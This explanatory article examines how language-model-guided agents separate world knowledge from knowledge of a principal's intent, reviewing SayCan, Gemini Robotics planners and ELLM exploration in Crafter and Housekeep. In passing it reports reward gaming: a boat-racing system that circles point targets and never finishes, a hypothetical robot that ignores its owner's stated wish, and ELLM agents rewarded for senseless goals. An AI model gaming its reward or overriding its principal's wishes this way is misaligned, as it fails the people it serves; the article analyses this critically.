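# World knowledge and knowledge of human intent in agents guided by language models

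## What separates knowing how the world works from knowing what someone wants?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. The program guesses the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an automatic procedure adjusts it to improve later guesses. Good guesses depend on many facts the writing describes, such as that cups break when they fall and that a drawer has to be open before anything goes into it. Engineers therefore use language models to guide agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings, choose an action and observe what follows. An agent may be a robot in a kitchen, a player in a video game, or a program that books travel and edits files.

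Most agents act on behalf of a person or body, which economists and legal scholars call the principal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their analysis of that relationship to artificial intelligence. To serve a principal well, an agent needs world knowledge, which covers what exists, what is possible and what follows from an action, regardless of who is asking. It also needs to know the principal's intent, which is what the principal wants done, including what the instruction leaves unsaid. Language models have given agents a lot of world knowledge. Whether agents also know their principals' intent, and whether they act on it, are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because a robot's mistakes can look the same whether it lacks world knowledge, doesn't know the intent or doesn't act on it.

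Suppose that the owner of a household robot tells it to clear the table. Among the cups and plates lies a half-finished jigsaw.

### Transitions and rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, has precise terms for this difference. Researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world may be in, the actions open to the agent, and two functions. ("Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next.) *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) defines the transition function T as the probability that an action moves the world from one state to another, and the reward function R as the immediate reward for taking an action in a state. T describes how the world works, while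 R describes what somebody wants, or at least what the designer wrote down as wanted.

The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation is its policy. Learning consists in finding a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the successive states and actions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. T determines which states are likely to appear in the sum, and R determines their rewards.

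A language model can play more than one role in this scheme. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model itself as the policy and tokens as its actions. The model can also serve as a world model, a learned estimate of how the environment behaves, which lets an agent simulate an action before taking it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents built on language models already use world models successfully.

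An example with invented numbers shows the different roles of T and R at the table. The robot has three options. It can break up the puzzle and box the pieces, which always succeeds. It can slide a board under the puzzle and carry it to the sideboard, which keeps the puzzle whole with probability 0.9. Or it can clear the cups and plates and leave the puzzle where it is, which also always succeeds. These probabilities are part of T. Roboticists call the 0.9 an affordance score, an estimate of the probability that a skill will succeed from the current state.

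Now consider three owners. The first needs the table for dinner and plans to finish the puzzle later, so she values a whole puzzle on the sideboard at 10, a whole puzzle still on the table at 4, and a puzzle in pieces at 0. The second has given up on the puzzle and values a boxed puzzle at 10, anything left on the sideboard at 3, and a puzzle still on the table at 0. The third wants to continue the puzzle after lunch and values a whole puzzle left exactly where it is at 10, a whole puzzle elsewhere at 6, and a puzzle in pieces at 0. For each action, the robot uses the owner's values as rewards and averages them over the possible results, weighting each by its probability.

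| What the owner wants | Box the pieces | Carry it on the board | Clear around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner at the table, puzzle later | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| The puzzle put away for good | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| To go on with it where it lies | 0 | 5.4 | 10 |

The best action differs from row to row, even though the house, the robot and T stay the same. Better knowledge of T can still change which action best serves a given wish. For example, if the robot learns that the board is too small and that the puzzle will survive the trip only three times in ten, carrying it is worth 3 to the owner who wants her dinner, and the robot does better to clear around it. But this kind of world knowledge doesn't help the robot work out which row it is in.

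Reinforcement learning has a standard way to represent this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes goal-conditioned processes, in which the reward depends on a goal g as well as on the state and action, and the policy takes g as an input. The same agent can then pursue many goals in one world with fixed dynamics T, but g has to come from outside T.

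### Learning the world without a purpose

An agent can learn T thoroughly with no R at all. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the agent's work into two phases. During exploration, the agent moves through an unknown environment and records states, actions and what followed, but receives no reward. During planning, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a near-optimal policy using only its records.

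Their algorithm first finds policies that reach every state the agent has a non-negligible chance of reaching. It runs those policies to gather data, estimates T from the data, and then uses that estimate to plan for each reward function it is given. Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this yields near-optimal policies for any number of reward functions without further exploration. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. In the worst case, not knowing the reward beforehand multiplies the number of practice episodes the agent needs by the number of states. A robot that knows it will only ever clear tables, for example, doesn't need to explore the attic. In the jigsaw example, the agent finishes exploring before anyone picks a reward function, so its records are the same whether the owner wants the puzzle whole or in its box, and can't be used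 to tell which.

More recent systems apply the same idea with neural networks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as one that trains on reward-free data and can then output approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions without further learning. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) motivates such models with a household robot that has to switch between chores without retraining. The model learns to describe each state s by a list of features, φ(s), and learns a family of policies, each labelled by a vector z. It treats a task as a reward of the form φ(s)ᵀz, a weighted sum of the features with z as the weights. Given a new reward function, the agent solves for the z that best reproduces it and runs the policy with that label. The three owners would then be represented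 by three vectors fed into one trained model. The T side also limits which wishes the agent can represent. If no feature distinguishes a whole puzzle from a broken one, no z can express the wish to keep it whole.

Somebody still has to supply the reward from which the agent computes z. Bagot (2026) points out in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* that existing methods assume the agent is given a set of states with their rewards. When the reward is a user's direct feedback, no such set exists, so the agent has to discover the reward by acting and seeing how the user responds, however well it already knows the environment. Bagot proposes using the trained model's own policies for that search.

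Unlike these agents, language models are trained on data that are far from reward-free. People wrote the text, and much of it concerns what they like, what annoys them and what they expect of each other. A language model therefore learns about both T and people's wishes from the same text, and engineers can query it about either. T and R describe different kinds of fact, but one model may hold both. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (2024), for example, describes language models that predict the next state and the reward together.

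### Four things an agent may have

A language model learns from text what people in general want, so the split between T and R is too coarse for agents that rely on such a model. It helps to separate four places where the robot can go wrong: its knowledge of what is possible, its knowledge of typical preferences, its knowledge of this principal's intent, and its disposition to act on that intent.

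Knowledge of what is possible concerns T. Suppose the robot understands that the owner wants the puzzle kept whole, but it picks the puzzle up by one edge and the pieces fall on the floor. The robot has misjudged feasibility, meaning whether it can carry out an action or reach a goal from the present state. Often the problem is grounding, which means tying a language model's words and predictions to the environment in which the agent acts. A model may have learned from text that people move jigsaws on boards but still fail to connect "board" with the baking tray on the shelf.

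A typical preference is what most people would want in a situation. Here the robot handles the jigsaw pieces without difficulty and tips them into the bin with the paper napkins. It predicted the result correctly but did not know that people who leave a puzzle half done generally want to keep the half they have done. That fact is about R, but an R averaged over many people. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) built a robot system around a similar case, a carefully assembled Lego sports car on a desk that needs tidying. They deliberately set individual tastes aside and used a language model's sense of normal behaviour as a starting assumption when nobody has told the robot anything more personal. A model's default is the action it chooses when it has no information about the principal's preferences.

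Intent also concerns R, but the R of one principal. This time the robot carries the puzzle intact to the sideboard, as most people would want. That default is sensible, but it is wrong here because the owner gave up on the puzzle a week ago and wanted it back in its box.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related case in which a robot, rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, ignores a vase in its path. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase because she understands that custom and law add an unwritten term to her contract. Even that term depends on circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need at once, perhaps nobody cares about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that building AI able to learn a community's norms is a different research programme from building AI able to learn human preferences, since norms belong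 to a group and preferences to an individual. Norms also differ from typical preferences, since a community may condemn what most of its members would privately like. But both describe a population, so an agent could know both and still not know that the owner has lost interest in her jigsaw.

The owner's wish is in a sense a fact about the world, and a perfect model of the household would predict her reaction to seeing the sideboard. But the general knowledge that a language model takes from text fits all three owners equally well. To tell them apart, the agent needs evidence about the particular owner, such as a remark, a habit or the answer to a question, and inferring a wish from that evidence is a separate problem. Even if the robot predicts the owner's annoyance, it has no reason to avoid it unless annoyance lowers the reward that the robot pursues.

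Finally, an agent may know how the world works and what someone wants but not be disposed to act on that knowledge. At breakfast the owner said that the puzzle should stay where it was. The robot can correctly report what she wants, but it boxes the puzzle anyway because it was rewarded in training for bare tables. Its beliefs about T and about her wishes are accurate. The fault lies in its policy, which serves a different reward function from the one she would have written. Written rewards often differ from what people want. In a case that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount, OpenAI rewarded a system for points scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Telling the system what its designers had in mind would not have changed its behavior as long as its policy was directed only at scoring points.

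### Intent among other targets

"What the owner wants" can mean several things. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things with which an AI system might align, and the jigsaw illustrates how they differ. A robot that follows instructions literally clears everything off the table, including the puzzle. A robot that follows intentions does what the owner meant, which was to make room for dinner without losing the puzzle. Revealed preferences are those that a person's conduct suggests. If the owner has abandoned her last four puzzles, a robot that follows these preferences puts the fifth away. Informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew all the facts. If she knew that her guests had just cancelled, she might not want the table cleared. Interests concern what is objectively good for her, so they may favour putting the puzzle in the cupboard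 if it keeps her up until two every morning. Values concern what the robot morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it, and they may require it to return the puzzle to the neighbour's child who owns it.

From here on, intent means the intention behind an instruction, though this may not be the best target for an agent to follow. Gabriel thought intentions insufficient because people can form them in ignorance or in order to hurt others. For example, a robot could follow a burglar's intent perfectly and help with the burglary. He argued instead for fair principles that let a principal direct the agent within limits. He also observed that grasping the intention behind an instruction may require understanding the culture, institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. World knowledge therefore contributes to knowledge of intent, which is part of why the two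 are hard to tell apart in practice.

Intent alignment is the property that an agent is trying to do what its principal wants. Paul Christiano proposed this definition in 2018, and others dispute it. It refers only to the agent's disposition, and nobody can observe trying directly. Intent tracking, which is easier to observe, is behaviour that changes when the principal's wishes change and the rest of the world does not. For example, a robot that tracks intent will carry a puzzle to the sideboard if the owner means to finish it after dinner, but will box the pieces if she has given up on it, even though the cups, the board and the robot's gripper are exactly the same in both cases.

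## What does a language model contribute when it ranks a robot's next steps?

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, began the practice of weighting a language model's suggestions by affordance scores. They built their system, SayCan, at Google for a mobile robot with one arm and a gripper, working in an office kitchen. A language model alone was a poor guide for this robot. If somebody said they had spilled a drink, the model might recommend a vacuum cleaner, which the robot couldn't operate. If asked how a robot would fetch an apple, it might suggest going to a shop to buy one.

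SayCan gives each step two scores, one for how well it fits the request and one for how likely the robot is to manage it. Ahn and colleagues also ran the robot without the second score, so their results show fairly clearly what each score contributes.

### How SayCan chooses a step

The robot has a fixed set of skills, such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table". Each skill has a short text label, an affordance score and a policy that moves the robot.

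When a person makes a request, the software puts it into a prompt that ends with the first words of the robot's answer, "I would: 1." It doesn't let the language model finish the answer freely. Instead, it goes through the labels on the menu and computes the probability that the model assigns to each one as the next piece of text. The model can therefore only rank skills that the robot has. (GLAM and TWOSOME, two later systems, reuse this way of scoring a fixed list of actions.) For each skill, the software then multiplies that probability by the affordance score:

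p(skill text | instruction) × p(success | state, skill)

The robot performs the skill with the highest product. The software adds the skill's label to the answer as step 1 and repeats both calculations with the longer text and the new state of the kitchen. It stops when "done" has the highest product. After the spill, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the person.

Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by interpreting the first number as the probability that a skill is the right next step, and the second as the probability that the robot completes it. If a failed skill makes no progress, the product is proportional to the probability that trying the skill moves the task forward. This argument depends on the interpretation of the first number, but a language model computes the probability that certain words follow other words, which can change for reasons unrelated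 to the request. Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelled label, "a" in place of "an", or a prompt with too many examples about apples can distort the scores.

### Where feasibility comes from

The affordance score comes from the robot's value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the total reward an agent can expect from a given state. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if the robot completed a skill and 0 if it didn't, so the expected reward is the probability of success. Human raters watched videos of the robot and decided whether it had done what the skill's label described.

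SayCan thus has a reward function, but it rewards the robot for picking up the apple whether or not anyone wants it. The affordance score summarises part of T, the way the world responds to the robot's actions, and does not depend on what the person asks for.

In the kitchen tests, only the picking skills used a learned value function, and the team rescaled its output by hand. The score for going somewhere depended on the distance to a known location. Putting an object down always scored 1. "Done" scored 0.1, so that the robot would stop when nothing else was feasible. The scores were supposed to come from the robot's experience, but some came from engineers' assumptions, which didn't involve the person's wishes either.

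### What the language score reflects

The language score combines practical knowledge with a guess about what the person wants. Text contains plenty of evidence that sponges clean up spills and that you have to find a can before picking it up. It also contains evidence of what people tend to want. When someone who had just exercised asked for a drink and a snack to recover, the robot brought water and an apple rather than a soda and chips. This is a sensible default, though some people would prefer the soda.

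Some of the defaults come from the prompt, which contains 17 worked examples written by the researchers. In one, a person asks the robot to throw away a finished drink and bring a Mountain Dew. The example answer has the robot look for a Sprite can, although the person never mentioned Sprite. In another, a request for snacks leads to a Twix and some dried fruit.

The only information the formula uses about the speaker is the wording of the instruction. If two people say "bring me a snack" in the same kitchen, with everything in the same place, both get the same snack. A stated preference can change the score, and a few of the test instructions included one. In one, the speaker called Red Bull their favourite drink and asked for one, and in another, the speaker mentioned liking fruit and asked for something they would like.

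### The kitchen test

Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions in seven families, using 15 objects and 5 locations. The language model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Three people judged whether each plan could fulfill the instruction, and a plan counted as correct if two of them said it could. They used the same method to judge whether the robot then carried out the task. The table gives results from a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills. In the runs without affordance scores, the robot used whichever skill the language model ranked highest.

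| Family of instructions | Example | Correct plans without affordance scores | Correct plans with them | Tasks carried out with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Let go of the coke can | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract nouns | Bring me a fruit | 53% | 67% | 47% |
| Abstract verbs | Restock the rice chips | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| Structured | Move the rice chips to the far counter | 93% | 93% | 87% |
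| Embodiment | Put the coke on the counter, from various starting points | 18% | 64% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced | My favourite drink is Red Bull, bring one | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| Long tasks | Clear up a spill and fetch something to clean with | 67% | 73% | 47% |
| All 101 | | 67% | 84% | 74% |

The affordance scores helped most in the embodiment family, where the right first step depends on the robot's situation. For example, the team gave the same instruction about a coke can when the robot was beside the person, when it was at the table, and when it was already at the counter with the can in its gripper. Without affordance scores, the robot chose from the text alone and couldn't adjust its plan to these differences. The scores made no difference to the share of correct plans for the structured instructions, which spelled out what to do with which object.

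Replacing the language model with FLAN, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, reduced the share of correct plans from 84% to 70% overall and from 73% to 47% on long tasks. But in the embodiment family, the share was 64% with either model. That family has only eleven instructions, but the result fits the division of labour in the formula.

The robot still needed a language model. It completed none of the tasks when the team gave the whole instruction to a policy that had learned from human demonstrations, and 9% when software matched the instruction to the most similar known command. In a real office kitchen, the full system planned correctly 81% of the time and carried out 60% of the tasks, so most of the loss came from handling objects in less familiar surroundings.

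Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. These shares are rough because only about sixteen plans failed. On long tasks, the language model often ended the plan too soon, after the robot had fetched one of two objects. In the embodiment family, most failures came from affordance scores that were wrong about what was possible.

The test varied the robot's situation while keeping the instruction fixed, but it didn't include two people who used the same words to mean different things. The raters also weren't the people who wanted the snacks, so a plan to bring any fruit could pass for "bring me a fruit" even if the speaker had been hoping for an orange. The 84% therefore measures how often plans seemed reasonable to other people who read the same words, which is close to measuring typical preference. It doesn't measure how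 often the robot did what a particular speaker wanted.

### A snack that isn't an apple

The system had trouble with negation, as in the request "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Ahn and colleagues traced this to a known weakness of the language models of the time. The robot's skill at handling objects doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose the language model overlooks "isn't" and assigns 0.5 to picking up the apple and 0.3 to picking up the chips. If the robot succeeds with apples nine times in ten and with slippery bags of chips six times in ten, its success rates also favor the apple.

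Apple: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Chips: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The robot brings the apple. Even if engineers train it until it never drops a bag of chips, the chips score 0.3 and the apple still wins. The chips win only if the apple's affordance score falls below 0.36, perhaps because the apple has rolled behind the microwave. The robot then brings an acceptable snack, but only because it couldn't reach the wrong one. Multiplying by feasibility can't correct a mistaken reading of the wish, but a better reading can. If it lowers the apple's language score to 0.05, the apple's product is 0.045 and the chips win easily.

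Affordance scores can also overrule a language model's correct reading of what a person wants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that somebody asks for a drink after a run, and the model assigns 0.5 to water and 0.4 to soda. If the robot succeeds with the water bottle half the time and the soda can nine times in ten, water scores 0.25 and soda scores 0.36. The formula ranks soda first even if the person wanted only water, because it doesn't account for whether soda would be an acceptable substitute.

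Ahn and colleagues addressed the problem of negation with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model first wrote a sentence explaining what the user had asked for, and the software added that sentence to the prompt before scoring the skills. When a person asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model named lime soda in its explanation, and the robot's plan was based on that explanation.

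Chain-of-thought prompting changes the language score, which is the source of the mistake. It handled some negations, but the evidence is a few successful runs with no success rate, so we can't tell how often it would fail. The revised prompt also listed the objects in the scene and included a solved example in which a person asks for something that isn't a fruit.

### What robot planners use now

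Robot planners of 2025 and 2026 mostly don't multiply scores as SayCan did. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) places SayCan at one end of a spectrum, where a language model picks one skill at a time from a fixed menu. Inner Monologue, which followed SayCan in 2022, adds a written report of what happened, which the model receives before its next choice. At the other end of the spectrum, the model writes a program that calls the robot's camera and movement functions, and the program makes the choices as it runs.

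Some systems replace the affordance score with a strict rule. In *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025), software lists every action that is possible in the current state of a simulated household, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, chooses from the list. Every plan the system produced was executable, but a plan can be executable and still not complete the chore. With a rough plan from the same model as a guide, the system succeeded in 69% of attempts at ten simple chores, such as microwaving salmon. The failures don't necessarily mean that the model misread the user's wish, since it could also lose track of the task or run out of steps.

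*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for teams of real and simulated robots. Engineers write contracts that state when the robots may use each skill. A language model makes the plan, but ordinary code checks it against the contracts, and only that code can move the robots. In one simulated search, a contract kept a ground robot waiting until a drone had confirmed where the victim was.

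*Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (Bachner and Gamliel, 2025) uses a language model to fill gaps in a conventional planning program. In one task, the goal was an open bottle of beer on the table. The conventional planner found a seven-step plan that left the fridge open, because the goal didn't mention the fridge. The language model's plan had an eighth step, closing the fridge door. In another task, Bachner and Gamliel deleted the action that switches on a microwave, and the model identified what was missing.

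The missing switch is a matter of world knowledge, while wanting the fridge closed is a typical preference. An owner defrosting the fridge that afternoon would want the door left open.

### Planners that look at the scene

Many current systems pair two neural networks. The planner is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The controller is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a short command into movements. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, express this design as two probabilities:

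p(command | observations, instruction) and p(movement | observation, command)

The planner receives images of the scene, so its choice of command can already reflect what looks possible, without a separate estimate of feasibility. After a while, the controller hands control back to the planner. Some systems do this on a timer, and others use a success detector, a model that estimates whether the robot has completed the command.

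Hu and colleagues varied one component at a time, mainly in a simulator with a two-armed robot. Performance rose when the planner reasoned in text before choosing a command, and success detection worked better than the other ways of deciding when to hand back control. The planner's size had little effect, and Hu and colleagues suggest that most existing robot benchmarks don't require more knowledge than small models have. If so, a larger model's extra world knowledge would barely affect these scores.

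Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models follow this approach. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) uses the term "embodied reasoning" for a model's ability to connect objects and spatial concepts with the real world and use the result in robotics. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) pairs a planner trained for such reasoning with a separate action model. Asked to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, the planner looks up the weather forecast and, with permission, the user's itinerary, then sends the action model commands such as packing the rain jacket. The forecast provides world knowledge, and the itinerary provides evidence about the particular user, which SayCan's kitchen robot had only if the speaker mentioned it.

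The team tested the pair on eight long tasks and sorted the failures by cause. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the planner, 44.5% of the subtasks failed, compared with 22% with the specialised planner. Most of the improvement came from a fall in planning failures, from 25.5% to 9%. But the team counted any wrong plan or command as a planning failure, so the category mixes misunderstandings of the scene with misunderstandings of the user. Several tasks also depended on facts that the planner could look up, such as which foods suit somebody with a nut allergy. The figures are good evidence of better planning, but they don't show whether the specialised planner is better at working out what a user wants.

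*Gemini Robotics 1.5* mentions "intent" in a test of whether the action model can handle paraphrases, typing errors, other languages and more or less specific wording. The robot passes if it does the same thing when the same request is worded differently. A test of intent tracking would instead change what the person wants.

Google's current planner, which Hansen and Xu (2026) describe in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, tracks the robot's progress on continuous video and calls action models as tools. Similarly, in *VoLo* (2026), one vision-language model plans, monitors the robot and switches between an action model and simpler grasping routines. Such systems can detect a dropped bottle and try again. SayCan couldn't easily do this, because its only information about the world was the affordance scores for the next step.

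The success detectors that now partly replace affordance scores also make mistakes. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 correctly places a video frame in one of five stages of progress 57.4% of the time. Li and colleagues cite a test of thirteen detectors in which the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. They also cite an analysis of failed robot episodes, which found that about a quarter of the time the official success condition contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction hadn't mentioned, so a robot could do exactly what the person asked and still be counted as failing.

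Even a plan that matches what the user wants will fail if the controller doesn't follow it. *OGAM* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA, an openly available action model, on 87 unfamiliar instructions, of which 24 were feasible. The robot completed none of the feasible ones. In 43 of the 87 episodes, it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead, and mentioning the plate was enough to make it start handling the bowl. Newer action models may do better, including Google's most capable one, which Parada (2026) introduced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

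Hansen and Xu also announced a benchmark for planners that direct action models. Among other things, it tests whether a planner can assess what is physically feasible and whether it asks a person for clarification when it should. SayCan represented feasibility as an explicit number, but it had no way to ask for clarification because asking a question wasn't one of the robot's skills.

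## What does a language model contribute when it suggests goals to explore?

SayCan's robot starts with a request, but agents often have to learn skills before anyone has asked them for anything, so they need another way to decide what to practise. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) took the goals from a language model. In their method, ELLM ("Exploring with LLMs", or large language models), software describes the agent's surroundings in words, the language model suggests things to do, and the agent earns a reward when it does one of them.

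Their main test was in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. The game has 22 achievements, and many depend on earlier ones. To mine stone, for example, a player has to chop a tree, build a crafting table, chop another tree, make a wooden pickaxe at the table and then find some stone.

### Why agents explore badly

A reward is sparse if the agent gets it only at the end of a sequence like that one. Until the agent first reaches the reward, it has no reward to learn from and acts mostly at random. In this version of Crafter the agent has 260 actions, many of them nonsensical, such as eating a zombie. If only one action is right at each of three consecutive steps, an agent choosing at random gets all three right about once in 17.6 million attempts.

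A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, a bonus computed from the agent's own experience. Many of these bonuses reward novelty. The RND method rewards the agent for reaching situations where a neural network makes large prediction errors, since errors tend to be larger in unfamiliar places. APT rewards it for reaching states unlike those in its memory.

However, a lot of novelty is useless. A television showing static never repeats a picture, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors may never leave it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a later refinement that rewards learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error over time. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because its predictions never improve. But an agent can get better at endless pointless things, such as rearranging silverware in slightly new ways, an example from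 *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023).

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them the aim. Adults outscored agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures of exploration, although the agents had trained for a million steps. An agent with a reward tailored to the game did about as well as the adults on one measure, the average number of achievements per episode (one run of the game). Adults already know a good deal about trees, tools and cows, but Lidayan and colleagues point out that prior knowledge is no use to a reinforcement learning agent without an objective. ELLM gives the agent an objective based on such knowledge.

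### How ELLM turns suggestions into rewards

At each step, a captioning program describes what the agent sees, what it is carrying and whether it is hungry or hurt. In Crafter, the program takes these facts from the game's internal data. The language model, OpenAI's Codex, receives the caption, a list of verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" The software deletes any suggested goal the agent has already carried out in the same episode. Without this filter, the agent kept repeating a few easy goals.

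A second captioner describes what the agent has just done, such as "chop tree". Another language model, SentenceBERT, converts this caption c and each suggested goal g into vectors, E(c) and E(g), which point in similar directions if the texts have similar meanings. The software measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. If there are several suggestions, the software uses the highest similarity, Δmax. The reward is then:

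R_int = Δmax if Δmax > T, and 0 otherwise

The researchers choose the threshold T. Suppose T is 0.8 and the suggestions are "chop tree" and "drink water". An agent that chops a tree matches the first suggestion exactly and earns 1. If it places a stone instead, and the closer suggestion has a similarity of only 0.4, it earns nothing.

The reward therefore depends on wording as well as what the agent did. In one test, Du and colleagues replaced the second captioner with one trained partly on people's descriptions, and lowered T to 0.5 to allow more varied phrasing. People had described chopping grass by its result, collecting a sapling, so the agent got no credit for "chop grass" when it chopped grass. It often got that credit when it chopped a tree. The agent unlocked fewer achievements with this captioner but still did fairly well.

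### Two demands in one criterion

Du and colleagues want the goals to be diverse, context sensitive and common-sense sensitive. Diversity helps because nobody knows yet what task the agent will have to do, and a varied set of goals is more likely to include something similar. A goal is context sensitive if it is feasible in the present state, so "chop a tree" qualifies only if a tree is in view.

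Common-sense sensitivity means that goals should be feasible, which favours "chop a tree" over "drink a tree", and likely among the goals people care about, which favours "drink water" over "walk into lava". Drinking a tree is impossible, whatever the player wants. Walking into lava is feasible, and world knowledge includes the fact that it kills the player, but ranking it below drinking water also requires knowing that players usually want to survive.

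Neither demand is about what the agent's user wants. A tester looking for faults in the game might want the agent to walk into lava and even try to drink the trees, to see whether anything breaks. Unless the tester says so in the prompt, the model will steer the agent away from that behaviour.

### What the agent learned in Crafter

During training, the ELLM agent unlocked about 6 achievements per episode, while the agents that sought novelty stayed below 3. An "oracle" agent, which received exact rewards for a correct list of sensible and currently feasible goals, reached 9.

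One of the novelty agents had exact rewards and a bias towards new goals, like the oracle, but its list of goals also included nonsense such as drinking a tree. Most of the oracle's lead over this agent must come from leaving out the nonsense. The language model achieved roughly half of that gain without seeing the game's list of achievements.

Du and colleagues also sorted the goals that the model suggested and those for which the agent earned a reward.

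| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in Crafter | Build a house | 5.0% | 0% |

The game itself removes most suggestions that don't fit the situation, since an agent can't drink water where there isn't any. But the agent could still earn a reward for a senseless goal, such as mining grass, because the software counted a goal as achieved if the agent attempted the action in front of the right object. Almost a third of the rewarded goals were senseless in this way.

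The researchers then chose seven tasks, such as attacking a cow, and gave each its own reward. A new agent learned each task, taking half of its exploratory moves from the policy trained in the first stage. ELLM was the only method that made some progress on all seven. One task was to chop four trees in a row, which the filter against repeated goals had discouraged during training. The language model had contributed useful practice before the researchers specified what they wanted done.

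### Tidying rooms

The second test used Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot puts misplaced household objects where they belong. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each, including a helmet, a vase and a bottle of mustard. For every combination of object and place, the software queried a language model about whether the object should go there. The robot earned rewards for picking up misplaced objects and for putting them in places for which the model had answered yes. The table compares the model's answers with correct placements the simulator's makers had collected from crowd workers.

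| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct placements that the model accepted | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect placements that it rejected | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

In three of the four rooms, the ELLM robot put more objects away correctly during training than the robots that sought novelty. It did much better in the first two rooms, where the language model's judgments of where objects belong best matched the crowdsourced judgments. Each object had only a few correct places, so wrongly rejecting even one could hurt the robot's performance a lot.

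Some of the model's answers that were counted as errors look reasonable. It accepted a vase on the living room table, which the official answers ruled out, and rejected a pan in the living room cabinet, which they allowed. Du and colleagues suggest that human disagreement probably explains such cases. If so, a model with more world knowledge wouldn't necessarily score higher, because some households keep pans in the living room and others don't, and no single answer suits both. Like SayCan with its snacks, ELLM would treat these households alike, since the software queries the model about each combination only once and doesn't mention who lives there.

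### The missing pickaxe

In Crafter, the language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. It did suggest mining stone without one, and the software sometimes rewarded the agent for trying. Because the reward depends on similarity to a suggested goal, making a pickaxe brings no reward unless its description happens to resemble another suggestion. The agent may make one by accident, but it has no particular reason to do so again. Without a pickaxe, it can't get the stone it needs to make better tools. Du and colleagues warn that an omission like this can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill.

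The language model could not correct the omission, because it received no feedback on how its suggestions turned out. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that an agent should be called curious only if it improves its predictions from what it observes and chooses actions for what it expects to learn. They also warn against mistaking knowledge from pretraining for something the agent learned in its environment. The language model that supplies ELLM's goals does not learn from the game as the policy does.

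Du and colleagues propose adding a novelty reward, telling the model what the agent has achieved, or giving it more information about the game. Any of these might fix the pickaxe problem, which is a gap in world knowledge. They are less likely to help when the model doesn't suggest a goal because few people would want it. The captions can also prevent the agent from learning something people do want. One of the seven later tasks was to plant two saplings in a row, but the captioner could not describe a row, so practice under ELLM could not have taught the agent to make one.

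### Are the goals human-meaningful?

Du and colleagues say that ELLM guides agents towards "human-meaningful" behaviour without a human in the loop. Nobody has to watch the agent or score its actions during training, but people wrote the captioner, the list of verbs and the examples in the prompt. Those examples contain seven goals, including six of the ten good goals for which the agent earned rewards.

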